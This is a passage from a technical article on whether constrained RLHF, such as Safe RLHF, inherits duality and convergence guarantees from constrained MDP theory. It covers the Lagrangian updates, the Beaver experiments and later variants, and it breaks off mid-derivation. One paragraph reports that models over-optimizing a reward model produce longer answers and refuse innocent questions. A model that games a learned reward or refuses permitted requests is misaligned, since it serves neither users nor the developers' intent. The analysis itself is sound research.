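# Whether constrained RLHF inherits the guarantees of constrained Markov decision process theory

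## Constrained decision problems and preference training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Annotators compare pairs of responses, a second network learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that this network scores highly. Constrained RLHF trains the model to maximize one learned signal, usually helpfulness, while keeping at least one other, usually harmfulness, below a threshold.

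The formulation comes from constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs), which are usually traced to Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Routledge, the publisher, describes the book's subject as a controller with several objectives at once, such as short delays and high throughput. Altman worked out which long-run frequencies of states and actions a controller can achieve, turned the constrained problem into a linear program, and derived the dual of that program with Lagrange multipliers. This work led to strong theorems. Constrained RLHF uses the setting in which they were proved, but whether each theorem applies to it depends on what that theorem assumes.

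### Decision processes with and without a constraint

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes an agent that acts in steps. At step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, collects a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The first state comes from a starting distribution $\mu$. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state, and its expected return is the reward it accumulates on average:

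$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim\mu,\ \pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a thermostat as its example. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target.

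Now suppose the electricity costs money. A CMDP adds a cost function $c(s,a)$, whose expected total $J_c(\pi)$ has the same form as the expected return, and a threshold $b$:

$$P^\star=\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le b.$$

A policy that meets the limit is feasible. Some authors write the constraint as a second reward that must stay above a floor, which is the same problem with the sign flipped.

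The constraint changes the nature of the solution, as a small example in Csaba Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows. There are two states, left and right. In the left state, the agent can stay, with reward 0 and cost 0, or cross to the right, with reward 1 and cost 1. In the right state, its only action has reward 1 and cost −1. Only the first step counts ($\gamma=0$), and expected cost must not exceed 0.

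Suppose the agent starts on the left with probability 3/4. If it always crosses, its expected reward is 1, but its expected cost is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, which is over the limit. If it never crosses, its expected cost is −1/4 and its expected reward is only 1/4. The best policy crosses with probability 1/3, which brings the expected cost to exactly 0 and the expected reward to 1/2. No deterministic feasible policy can match that reward. The right probability also depends on where the agent starts. If it is equally likely to start on either side, it can always cross, but if it always starts on the left, it must never cross. By contrast, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, point out that an ordinary MDP has one policy that is optimal from every starting state.

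### Learning from comparisons

RLHF usually begins with a model that has already learned to follow instructions from written demonstrations. This is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Annotators see a prompt $x$ with two responses and pick the better one. To turn choices into numbers, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons in which each response has a score $r(x,y)$ and the chance of winning depends on the difference:

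$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to win, a lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score. Training adjusts it to minimize $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the collected pairs, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. According to Lambert's textbook, InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT later followed, used roughly 10,000 demonstrations, 100,000 prompts with comparisons and another 100,000 prompts for the final stage.

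Comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to every score for that prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. It also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, a result from earlier work that Cai (2025) restates in *One Framework to Rule Them All*. This is harmless for a reward but not for a cost, because checking a cost against a threshold requires a scale with a fixed zero, which comparisons alone do not provide.

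In the last stage the language model becomes the policy and trains on the objective

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\ y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of training prompts, and the subtracted term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over responses the trained model produces, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference. The penalty exists because the reward model only approximates what people want. Lambert's *Lecture 1*, from a course based on the textbook, lists the symptoms of optimizing the reward model too hard: scores keep rising while quality falls, answers get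 longer, and the model refuses innocent questions, such as how to kill a Linux process.

The usual optimizer is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It samples responses, scores them, and raises the probability of tokens in responses that scored better than expected, while lowering it for tokens in those that scored worse. It also clips the ratio between new and old token probabilities, which removes the incentive to change the policy much in a single update.

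### Writing text as a decision process

To apply CMDP theory to any of this, text generation has to become a decision process. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, spell out the standard translation. A token is a word or piece of a word. The state is the prompt plus every token generated so far, and the action is the next token. The transition appends that token to the text, with no randomness at all. The process starts from a distribution over prompts and stops when the model emits a special end token, and only then does the reward model's score arrive. (The KL penalty does accrue token by token.)

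The whole response can equally count as one action. This makes the problem a contextual bandit, in which the agent sees a context (here, the prompt), makes one choice, and receives one score before the episode ends.

| Part of the process | Token by token | Whole response |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A prompt from the training distribution | The same |
| State | Prompt plus tokens so far | The prompt |
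| Action | The next token | The complete response |
| Transition | Append the token, with certainty | None |
| Reward and cost | Scores at the final token | Scores of the response |

The two descriptions agree because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, $\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$. Any distribution over complete responses can be factored into next-token probabilities, and any next-token probabilities under which generation eventually stops define a distribution over responses. If the scores depend only on the finished text, expected reward and expected cost are the same in both descriptions.

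Researchers disagree over which view to use. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) favours the token-level process because the bandit view ignores how text is generated and does not allow rewards on individual tokens. The bandit view makes feedback sparse, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) acknowledges, but it also spares the learner from exploring how the environment behaves, since the result of appending a token is already known. Rafailov and colleagues see something of a contradiction in the common practice of learning the reward as if for a bandit and then optimizing it token by token. The choice of view affects how efficiently a model learns, but it does not change which response distribution is best when the scores come at the end.

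Much of CMDP theory concerns processes that run forever with $\gamma<1$, whereas RLHF normally sets $\gamma=1$ and every response ends. The bandit view also removes this mismatch, because a single step leaves nothing to discount. For the token-level process, Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* provides relevant theory by treating undiscounted totals directly.

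The number of possible responses creates a different kind of difficulty. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. This set is finite, so results for finite problems apply to it in principle. But it is too large for a table of probabilities, so a neural network has to represent the policy.

Constrained RLHF then keeps the objective above and adds the condition

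$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\ y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[c(x,y)\big]\le b,$$

where $c$ is a second trained network, the cost model. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, were by their own account the first to join the two fields in this way.

### The Lagrangian and its dual

The standard way to handle a constraint is to put a price on it. The Lagrangian is the reward objective minus a multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$ times the constraint violation:

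$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-b\big).$$

In RLHF, $J_r$ includes the KL penalty. For a fixed $\lambda$ the constraint has gone, and what remains is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $r-\lambda c$. The dual function records the best value of that problem at each price:

$$d(\lambda)=\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda).$$

For every $\lambda\ge0$, the dual value $d(\lambda)$ is an upper bound on the constrained optimum $P^\star$. The best feasible policy has $J_c\le b$, so its Lagrangian is at least its reward, $P^\star$, and the maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies is at least as large. The dual problem is to find the lowest of these bounds, $D^\star=\min_{\lambda\ge0}d(\lambda)$. Strong duality holds when the duality gap, $D^\star-P^\star$, is zero.

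The function $d$ is useful because it is convex however badly behaved the original problem is, since it is a maximum of functions that are linear in $\lambda$. With one constraint, $\lambda$ is a single number. Evaluating $d$ is the hard part, because each evaluation requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem.

Theorems about the gap usually assume Slater's condition, which requires at least one allowed policy to satisfy the constraint strictly, $J_c(\pi)<b$. The two-state agent meets this condition when it starts on the left with probability 3/4, because never crossing has a cost of −1/4 and the limit is 0. If it always starts on the left, the lowest cost it can reach is exactly 0 and the condition fails. The gap still happens to be zero in that case, but every multiplier from 1 upward solves the dual problem, so the optimal multipliers have no upper bound.

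For the three-in-four start, the best response when $\lambda<1$ is always to cross, so the dual function is $d(\lambda)=1-\lambda/2$. When $\lambda>1$, the best response is never to cross, and $d(\lambda)=1/4+\lambda/4$. The two lines meet at $\lambda=1$, where $d(\lambda)=1/2$ equals the constrained optimum found earlier.

### What a guarantee can mean

In CMDP theory, "guarantee" covers three separate claims: the dual problem has the same value as the original, an algorithm reaches this value, and the algorithm's final policy satisfies the constraint.

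Equality of value is the claim that $D^\star=P^\star$. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved it for bounded rewards under Slater's condition, with every possible policy allowed. The equality does not provide a procedure for finding either value.

Convergence needs a separate theorem, and Paternain and colleagues prove one for dual descent. In this method, the learner trains a policy with the multiplier $\lambda$ held fixed, measures the violation, raises $\lambda$ if the policy is over the limit and lowers it if there is slack, then repeats. The theorem bounds the number of repetitions by $\|\lambda_0-\lambda^\star\|^2/(2\eta\varepsilon)$, where $\lambda_0$ is the initial multiplier, $\lambda^\star$ the optimal one, $\eta$ the step size and $\varepsilon$ the desired accuracy. The proof assumes that each round of training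 comes within a fixed error of the best possible policy for the current $\lambda$. The guarantee applies only to the value of the dual function $d(\lambda)$, which can be close to $P^\star$ while the current policy is over the limit.

The two-state agent does this. At the optimal multiplier, $\lambda=1$, every policy has the same Lagrangian, 1/2, including the one that always crosses and exceeds the cost limit by 1/2. Maximizing the Lagrangian exactly at the optimal multiplier can therefore still produce an infeasible policy. Adjusting the multiplier step by step does not solve the problem. The agent always crosses when the multiplier is just below 1 and never crosses when it is just above 1, so the multiplier oscillates around 1. Averaged over a long run with small steps, the agent crosses about one time in three, as it should, but no single policy along the way need cross at that rate.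 Ding, Wei and colleagues connect this kind of oscillation to constraint violations in practice.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that the trouble extends beyond one-step toy problems. In their example, an agent patrols three regions and must spend at least a third of its time in each of two of them and as much of the remaining time as possible in the third. Choosing at random between the available moves solves the task, but no fixed weighting of the rewards makes that policy the only optimal one. They prove that an agent that keeps updating its multipliers while it acts will satisfy the constraints in the long run and earn close to the best reward. They also stress that if the process is stopped at some step, the current policy is not guaranteed to be close to optimal. A developer who releases a language model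 normally stops the updates and ships one set of weights.

These examples produce ties because, without a KL penalty, more than one policy can be optimal for a given Lagrange multiplier. RLHF's KL penalty makes the objective strictly concave in the response distribution, so each multiplier has exactly one optimal distribution. This removes the ties if training can search over all distributions, but strict concavity guarantees much less when training searches over a network's weights.

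All three guarantees concern an expectation, under a known cost function and a fixed distribution of starting states. In the two-state problem, the limit holds only on average, because credits from starts on the right offset the crossings on the left, each of which still has a cost of 1. The cost function is correct by definition, whereas the cost model in RLHF is an estimate trained on human labels. The policy that crosses one time in three is feasible for the starting distribution it was computed for, but if the share of starts on the left rises from three in four to nine in ten, the same policy's expected cost rises from 0 to 0.2, which is over the limit.

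## How Safe RLHF trains a model under a cost constraint

In Safe RLHF, developed by Dai and colleagues at Peking University, annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately instead of giving one overall preference, as they do in ordinary RLHF. The reward model is trained on the helpfulness judgements and the cost model on the harmlessness judgements.

### From annotation to scores

Annotators first check each response individually, in the context of its prompt, against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, privacy violation, financial crime, self-harm and child abuse. A response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any category. The categories come from *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier dataset from the same group. Annotators then rank pairs of responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

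The helpfulness and harmlessness rankings can conflict. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and the other starts to give advice. The advice ranks higher for helpfulness because it does what the user asked, while the refusal ranks higher for harmlessness and is the only response labeled safe.

Annotators also agreed somewhat more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.00% and 66.53% of the time) than when they gave a single overall preference (61.65%). They still disagreed on roughly one judgement in three, so both networks learn from noisy labels.

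The reward model and the cost model both start from LLaMA-7B, a pretrained language model from Meta. The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings through the Bradley-Terry loss. The cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safe/unsafe labels. The labels set a fixed zero point, which comparisons alone cannot do, so that a positive score means a response is unsafe and a negative score means it is safe.

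### The objective and its two updates

Dai and colleagues start from the strict requirement that no response the model can produce to any training prompt has a positive cost. They consider this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning and replace it with the limit $b$ on average cost (written $-d$ in the paper). Setting $b$ below zero is meant to leave a safety margin. On the logistic scale used to fit the cost model to the labels, a score of −3 corresponds to about a 5% chance that a response is unsafe.

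They then turn the constrained problem into

$$\min_\theta\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big[-J_r(\theta)+\lambda\big(J_c(\theta)-b\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the language model's weights. They call this the Lagrangian dual form, but with the operations in this order it is still the original problem. If a policy is over the limit, the inner maximization can raise $\lambda$ forever and make the objective infinite, so only feasible policies are in the running. The dual problem puts $\lambda$ on the outside. Swapping the two is harmless when the duality gap is zero, and Dai and colleagues do not discuss whether it is. In practice, their algorithm solves neither problem exactly. It alternates between a small step on the weights and a small step on the multiplier.

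The step on the weights uses PPO. The algorithm splits the KL penalty in half, subtracting one half from the reward and adding the other to the cost. PPO computes a loss for each of these two signals, $\mathcal L_r$ and $\mathcal L_c$, and combines them:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\Big[\mathcal L_r(\theta)-\lambda\,\mathcal L_c(\theta)\Big].$$

Each loss is the negative of its reward or cost signal, so minimizing the combination pushes reward up and cost down. The factor $1/(1+\lambda)$ keeps a large multiplier from producing very large updates. At $\lambda=1$, reward and cost each have half the weight, and at $\lambda=4$, reward has 20% and cost has 80%.

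The normalization also changes the KL penalty. Because half of the penalty sits in each signal, its coefficient in the combined loss is always $\beta/2$, while the weight on the reward shrinks as $\lambda$ grows. Multiplying through by $1+\lambda$, and leaving PPO's clipping aside, gives the objective that the model is really training on:

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[c]-(1+\lambda)\frac{\beta}{2}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

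With $\beta=0.1$, the effective KL coefficient is 0.1 at $\lambda=1$ and 0.25 at $\lambda=4$. In the version Dai and colleagues published at ICLR 2024, each signal carries the full $\beta$, which doubles these values. Either way, a tighter constraint pulls the model harder towards the reference model, whereas the usual Lagrangian keeps the KL coefficient fixed at $\beta$. Even if training could search over all response distributions and settled at some multiplier $\lambda^\star$, it would solve a constrained problem that nobody chose in advance, because its KL coefficient depends on $\lambda^\star$.

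The training objective includes another term, outside the Lagrangian, that keeps training the model on existing text during reinforcement learning. Dai and colleagues used instruction-following examples for this because they had no access to LLaMA's pretraining data.

The step on the multiplier is

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,\big(J_c(\theta_k)-b\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and a moving average of recent cost-model scores stands in for $J_c$. This is gradient ascent on the constraint term, with $\ln\lambda$ as the variable, so that $\lambda$ always stays positive. Suppose $\alpha=0.01$ and average cost is 2 points over the limit. A multiplier of 1 then grows by 2% in one step, whereas a multiplier of 0.1 grows by only 0.2%.

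The cost signal in the policy step includes a KL term, but the moving average does not, so the two steps use slightly different constraints.

### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

In 2023, Dai and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction-following examples. Alpaca-7B suited the experiment because it gave harmful and harmless answers in roughly equal numbers. They ran the pipeline three times, producing Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. In each round they collected responses from the current model, had people label them, trained new reward and cost models, and ran reinforcement learning. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also attacked the current model by hand (red-teaming) and added prompts similar to those that had succeeded.

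| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost, $b$ | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting multiplier | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multiplier step size, $\alpha$ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Weight on the ordinary-text loss | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Red-teaming prompts | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Labelled pairs | 31,335 | 30,523 | 33,300 |
| Pairs with both responses unsafe | 13,687 | 6,339 | 1,973 |

The KL coefficient $\beta$ was 0.1 throughout. Annotation and quality control took about three weeks per round, while training took 10 to 20 hours on eight graphics cards. Annotation cost about $70,000 in total.

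On a separate evaluation set, human annotators marked 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses as harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. In head-to-head comparisons, human judges rated Beaver-v3 above Alpaca-7B by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, those leads correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the leads were 245 and 268 points.

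Harmful responses fell sharply, but this does not test the constraint, which limited the average score of a cost model on training prompts. The 2.45% is the share of responses to other prompts that people judged harmful. The fall also does not isolate the effect of the multiplier, because every round used new labels, new reward and cost models, and a different mix of prompts.

Each round also used the previous round's model as its reference model, so the KL penalty never tied Beaver-v3 directly to Alpaca-7B. The experiment was a series of three constrained problems with different rewards, costs, prompts and reference models, so a theorem about a fixed CMDP could apply to one round at most.

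According to an appendix to the conference version, Dai and colleagues chose a model from each run by comparing checkpoints from different training steps, rather than automatically keeping the last one. They used a small human evaluation and the scores of reward and cost models trained on data from all three rounds to pick a checkpoint that had trained enough without over-optimizing the learned scores. They did the same for the competing methods, so the comparisons are fair in this respect. But convergence theorems apply to the final policy of a run, or an average over the run, and don't cover a checkpoint that people select by hand.

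### Adjusted and fixed weights

A simpler alternative is to train on $r-wc$ with a fixed weight $w$. Dai and colleagues tried seven values: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with Alpaca-7B's. The two lowest weights and the three highest improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but their gains were still smaller than Safe RLHF's.

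This result is harder to explain from CMDP theory than it looks. For a fixed multiplier, the Lagrangian is the same as a fixed-weight objective with $w=\lambda$. If the duality gap is zero and the KL penalty gives each multiplier a single best distribution, then training with $w=\lambda^\star$ should produce the constrained optimum without adjusting the weight during training. An adaptive method with the same cost limit and KL coefficient should then match the best fixed weight but cannot beat it.

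The gap has several possible explanations, which the experiment does not separate. The seven weights may have missed the right value, since only 1 and 2 lie between 0.5 and 5. The path that training takes may matter, because PPO does not find the exact optimum for any weight. The KL penalty may also have contributed, since Safe RLHF changes its effective strength along with $\lambda$. The experiment still supports the practical claim that adjusting the multiplier worked better than a coarse search over weights.

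*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer evidence of the benefit of adjusting the multiplier during training. It applies the method to models that take images as well as text, and compares fixed and adjustable multipliers from several starting values on Qwen2-VL-7B. With a fixed multiplier, results depended heavily on the value chosen, and extreme values led to gibberish. With an adjustable multiplier, the trained model won about 70% of comparisons on both helpfulness and safety from every starting value, so developers do not need to guess a good value beforehand. This result does not establish whether the multiplier reaches its optimal value.

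### What the paper takes from CMDP theory

Dai and colleagues cite Altman for the definition of a CMDP, a 2017 paper by Chow and colleagues on risk-constrained reinforcement learning for the strict form of the objective, and Bertsekas's *Nonlinear Programming* for the Lagrangian method. They take the problem's formulation and a method for solving it from these works, but they do not invoke a theorem on the duality gap or check Slater's condition. They also do not prove that the alternating updates converge, or bound how far the finished model may exceed the limit. In their only theoretical argument, they show that the cost model's label loss fits the Bradley-Terry framework if one imagines a response exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe.

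A later paper, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), treats constrained reinforcement learning as one case of a min-max problem, in which the policy trains against the worst choice of a second variable. It proves that alternating updates converge to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, though this point need not be the best policy. The proof also requires the objective to be strongly concave in the second variable, which in constrained training is the multiplier $\lambda$. The ordinary Lagrangian is linear in $\lambda$, so it would need an extra term for the theorem to apply. The paper also tests the algorithm on the Safe RLHF objective, using the very small language model Pythia-70m with the Beaver reward and cost models.

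### Later datasets and variants

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduced a larger dataset, with 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-answer pairs and 166,800 preference comparisons. It uses 19 harm categories instead of 14 and grades unsafe answers as minor, moderate or severe. GPT-4 suggests labels and gives reasons, and human annotators make the final judgement.

The same team repeated Safe RLHF on Alpaca-style models built from Llama 1, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The table shows each trained model's win rate against the model it started from, with ordinary RLHF on a single overall preference for comparison.

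| Base model | Harmlessness, Safe RLHF | Harmlessness, RLHF | Helpfulness, Safe RLHF | Helpfulness, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 86.5% | 86.1% | 87.3% | 81.4% |
| Llama 2 | 94.0% | 88.6% | 87.4% | 84.3% |
| Llama 3 | 92.5% | 86.8% | 87.8% | 82.5% |

Safe RLHF did better in every comparison, though the difference in harmlessness on Llama 1 was negligible. The two methods use different labels as well as different algorithms, so the constraint alone may not explain the advantage.

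Research on text models has continued to use small, old models. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses Alpaca-7B with a 10,000-sample version of the dataset for its safety experiments. Results at this scale do not show how the method behaves on current frontier models, or whether any developer has used it in a released product.

Several variants keep the goal and change the machinery:

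- *Training cost.* Safe RLHF has to train a reward model, a cost model and the language model itself. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) objects to the memory and computation this takes, and builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. SafeDPO also replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning.
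- *The constraint.* HC-RLHF asks for the limit to hold with high confidence, and RAD compares whole distributions of cost where Safe RLHF compares averages. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty.
- *When the trade-off happens.* *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights alone and balances reward against cost while the model generates text.

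*Safe RLHF-V*, which extends the method to images, puts a ceiling on the multiplier $\lambda$ because Ji and colleagues found that unrestricted updates could make the model collapse. In their training run, the multiplier rose quickly to the ceiling, stayed there while the model became safer, then oscillated and finally fell to zero. The ceiling stabilizes training, but if it is below the optimal multiplier, the method can't put enough weight on the cost.

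The results show a compromise between safety and helpfulness. On the paper's own benchmark, with GPT-4o as the judge, the constrained version of the image-and-text model LLaVA-1.5-7B beat the original in 57.9% of safety comparisons and 77.0% of helpfulness comparisons. PPO trained on safety alone won 95.7% of the safety comparisons. A constraint only requires enough safety to meet the limit, so a method that maximizes safety can easily score higher on safety than the constrained method.

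Robotics researchers have adopted the CMDP formulation for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), SafeVLA maximizes task success while keeping several safety costs within separate budgets. These costs build up over many steps in a physical environment, so the problem is closer to the sequential processes of classical CMDP theory than scoring a single response is. *SafeDojo* (2026) predicts the costs with a video model so that the robot can learn from simulated collisions.

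In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) argue that Lagrangian training on expected cost often leaves some violations in place or makes robots too cautious. Their method learns which states a robot can still safely recover from, pursues reward within that region, and switches to recovery near its edge. Across five benchmarks, it cut cumulative safety cost by an average of 57% relative to SafeVLA and raised the task success rate by 0.13.

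## Strong duality when any response distribution is allowed

Safe RLHF alternates between updating the model and updating the multiplier, which is a reasonable way to solve the constrained problem if the duality gap is zero. In convex optimization, Slater's condition guarantees a zero gap when the objective is concave and the constraint convex. CMDPs do not meet these convexity requirements, at least when the variables are a policy's action probabilities.

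Expected return is not a concave function of a policy's next-token probabilities. For example, suppose a model writes two tokens, each either *a* or *b*, and the reward is 1 for the response *aa* and 0 for anything else. A policy that always writes *a* has an expected return of 1, and one that always writes *b* has a return of 0. Averaging their next-token probabilities gives a policy that chooses *a* or *b* with equal probability for each token. It writes *aa* a quarter of the time, so its expected return is 1/4, whereas a concave function would be at least 1/2 at that midpoint.

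A better way to average two policies is to toss one coin at the start and let it decide which policy writes the whole response. The response *aa* then comes up half the time, so the return is exactly the average of the two returns. A single policy can produce the same distribution of responses without the coin by choosing the first token at random and then repeating it.

### Why the gap is zero in a CMDP

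The general version of this trick uses occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in each state taking each action:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

Expected return is the sum of $r(s,a)\,\rho_\pi(s,a)$ over states and actions, divided by $1-\gamma$, so it is linear in $\rho_\pi$, as is expected cost. The set of achievable occupancy measures is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is the occupancy measure of some policy. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) explains that, with finitely many states and actions, a measure is achievable exactly when it satisfies linear equations that balance the flow into and out of each state. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) treats processes with a fixed number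 of steps and recovers the policy by dividing, $\pi(a\mid s)=\rho(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')$. In the two-token example, this division produces the policy that repeats its first token.

Paternain and colleagues use this convexity to prove their Theorem 1. Let $P(b)$ be the highest expected reward at cost limit $b$, and let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be optimal policies for limits $b_1$ and $b_2$. Some policy has an occupancy measure halfway between those of $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. Its cost is at most $(b_1+b_2)/2$ and its reward is the average of $P(b_1)$ and $P(b_2)$, so $P((b_1+b_2)/2)$ is at least that average. The same argument works for any other weighting. If no policy can meet one of the limits, $P$ is $-\infty$ there and the inequality holds trivially. So $P$ is concave, even though expected return is not concave in the policy.

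The rest is a picture of a concave curve lying below its tangent. Let $\lambda^\star$ be the slope of $P$ at the actual limit $b$ (or any tangent's slope, if the curve has a corner there). Then for every policy $\pi$, feasible or not,

$$J_r(\pi)\le P\big(J_c(\pi)\big)\le P(b)+\lambda^\star\big(J_c(\pi)-b\big).$$

Moving the last term to the left gives $L(\pi,\lambda^\star)\le P(b)$ for all policies, so $d(\lambda^\star)\le P^\star$. Every dual value is at least $P^\star$, so $d(\lambda^\star)=P^\star$ and the duality gap is zero. For the two-state agent that starts on the left with probability 3/4, $P(b)=b+1/2$ for limits $b$ between −1/4 and 1/2. The slope is 1, the optimal multiplier found earlier.

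Slater's condition ensures that such a tangent exists with a finite slope. It places $b$ strictly above the lowest achievable cost, away from the edge where $P$ drops to $-\infty$ and the curve can become vertical. It also limits how large the multiplier can be. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, show that if some policy $\bar\pi$ beats the limit by a margin $\xi$, then

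$$\lambda^\star\le\frac{P^\star-J_r(\bar\pi)}{\xi}.$$

If a very safe policy gives up 10 points of reward and beats the limit by 2, the multiplier is at most 5. If it beats the limit by only 0.1, the bound rises to 100. In a finite CMDP, the duality gap is zero even without Slater's condition, because the problem is a feasible linear program in the occupancy measure. This is why the two-state agent had no gap even when it always started on the left.

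The theorem requires randomized policies. If the two-state agent has to be deterministic, its best feasible reward falls from 1/2 to 1/4 while the dual optimum stays at 1/2, which leaves a gap of 1/4. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) attributes this problem to the set of occupancy measures of deterministic policies, which need not be convex. It also shows that the gap is zero in continuous spaces under an extra assumption that rules out isolated points of positive probability. A language model is a randomized policy when it samples its tokens, but not when it always outputs the most likely one.

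Theorem 1 also does not cover RLHF's KL penalty, because it applies only to rewards that are fixed functions of state and action, and the penalty depends on the policy's own probabilities. Paternain and colleagues remark that their theorems do not cover limits on divergence, though they would not be surprised if the result could be adapted. For a language model that answers in a single turn, a simpler argument covers the KL penalty.

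### The single-turn problem is already convex

When the whole response counts as one action, the occupancy measure of a prompt and response is the prompt's probability times $\pi(y\mid x)$. Averaging two response distributions is then the same as tossing one coin at the start to choose between them, and no change of variables is needed. In the two-token example, the variables are the probabilities of *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb*, and expected reward is linear in them.

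In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) treat constrained RLHF as a convex optimization problem over response distributions, since expected reward and expected cost are linear in the distribution and the KL divergence is convex. Latham and Moharrami (2026) add in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* that the objective is strictly concave, so the optimal policy is unique. When Slater's condition holds, the duality gap is zero by standard convex duality. Theorem 1 also applies here, but isn't needed for this result.

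The single-turn problem also has something that a general CMDP lacks, an explicit formula for the best policy at each multiplier. To keep the formulas short, let $c$ now stand for the cost minus the limit $b$, so that the constraint reads $\mathbb{E}[c]\le 0$. For a fixed $\lambda$ and a single prompt, the task is to maximize $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r-\lambda c]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Define

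$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y))/\beta}}{Z_\lambda(x)},\qquad Z_\lambda(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{(r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y))/\beta}\big],$$

where $Z_\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r-\lambda c=\beta\log(\pi_\lambda/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z_\lambda$. Substituting this into the objective, as the proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) does for an ordinary reward, turns it into

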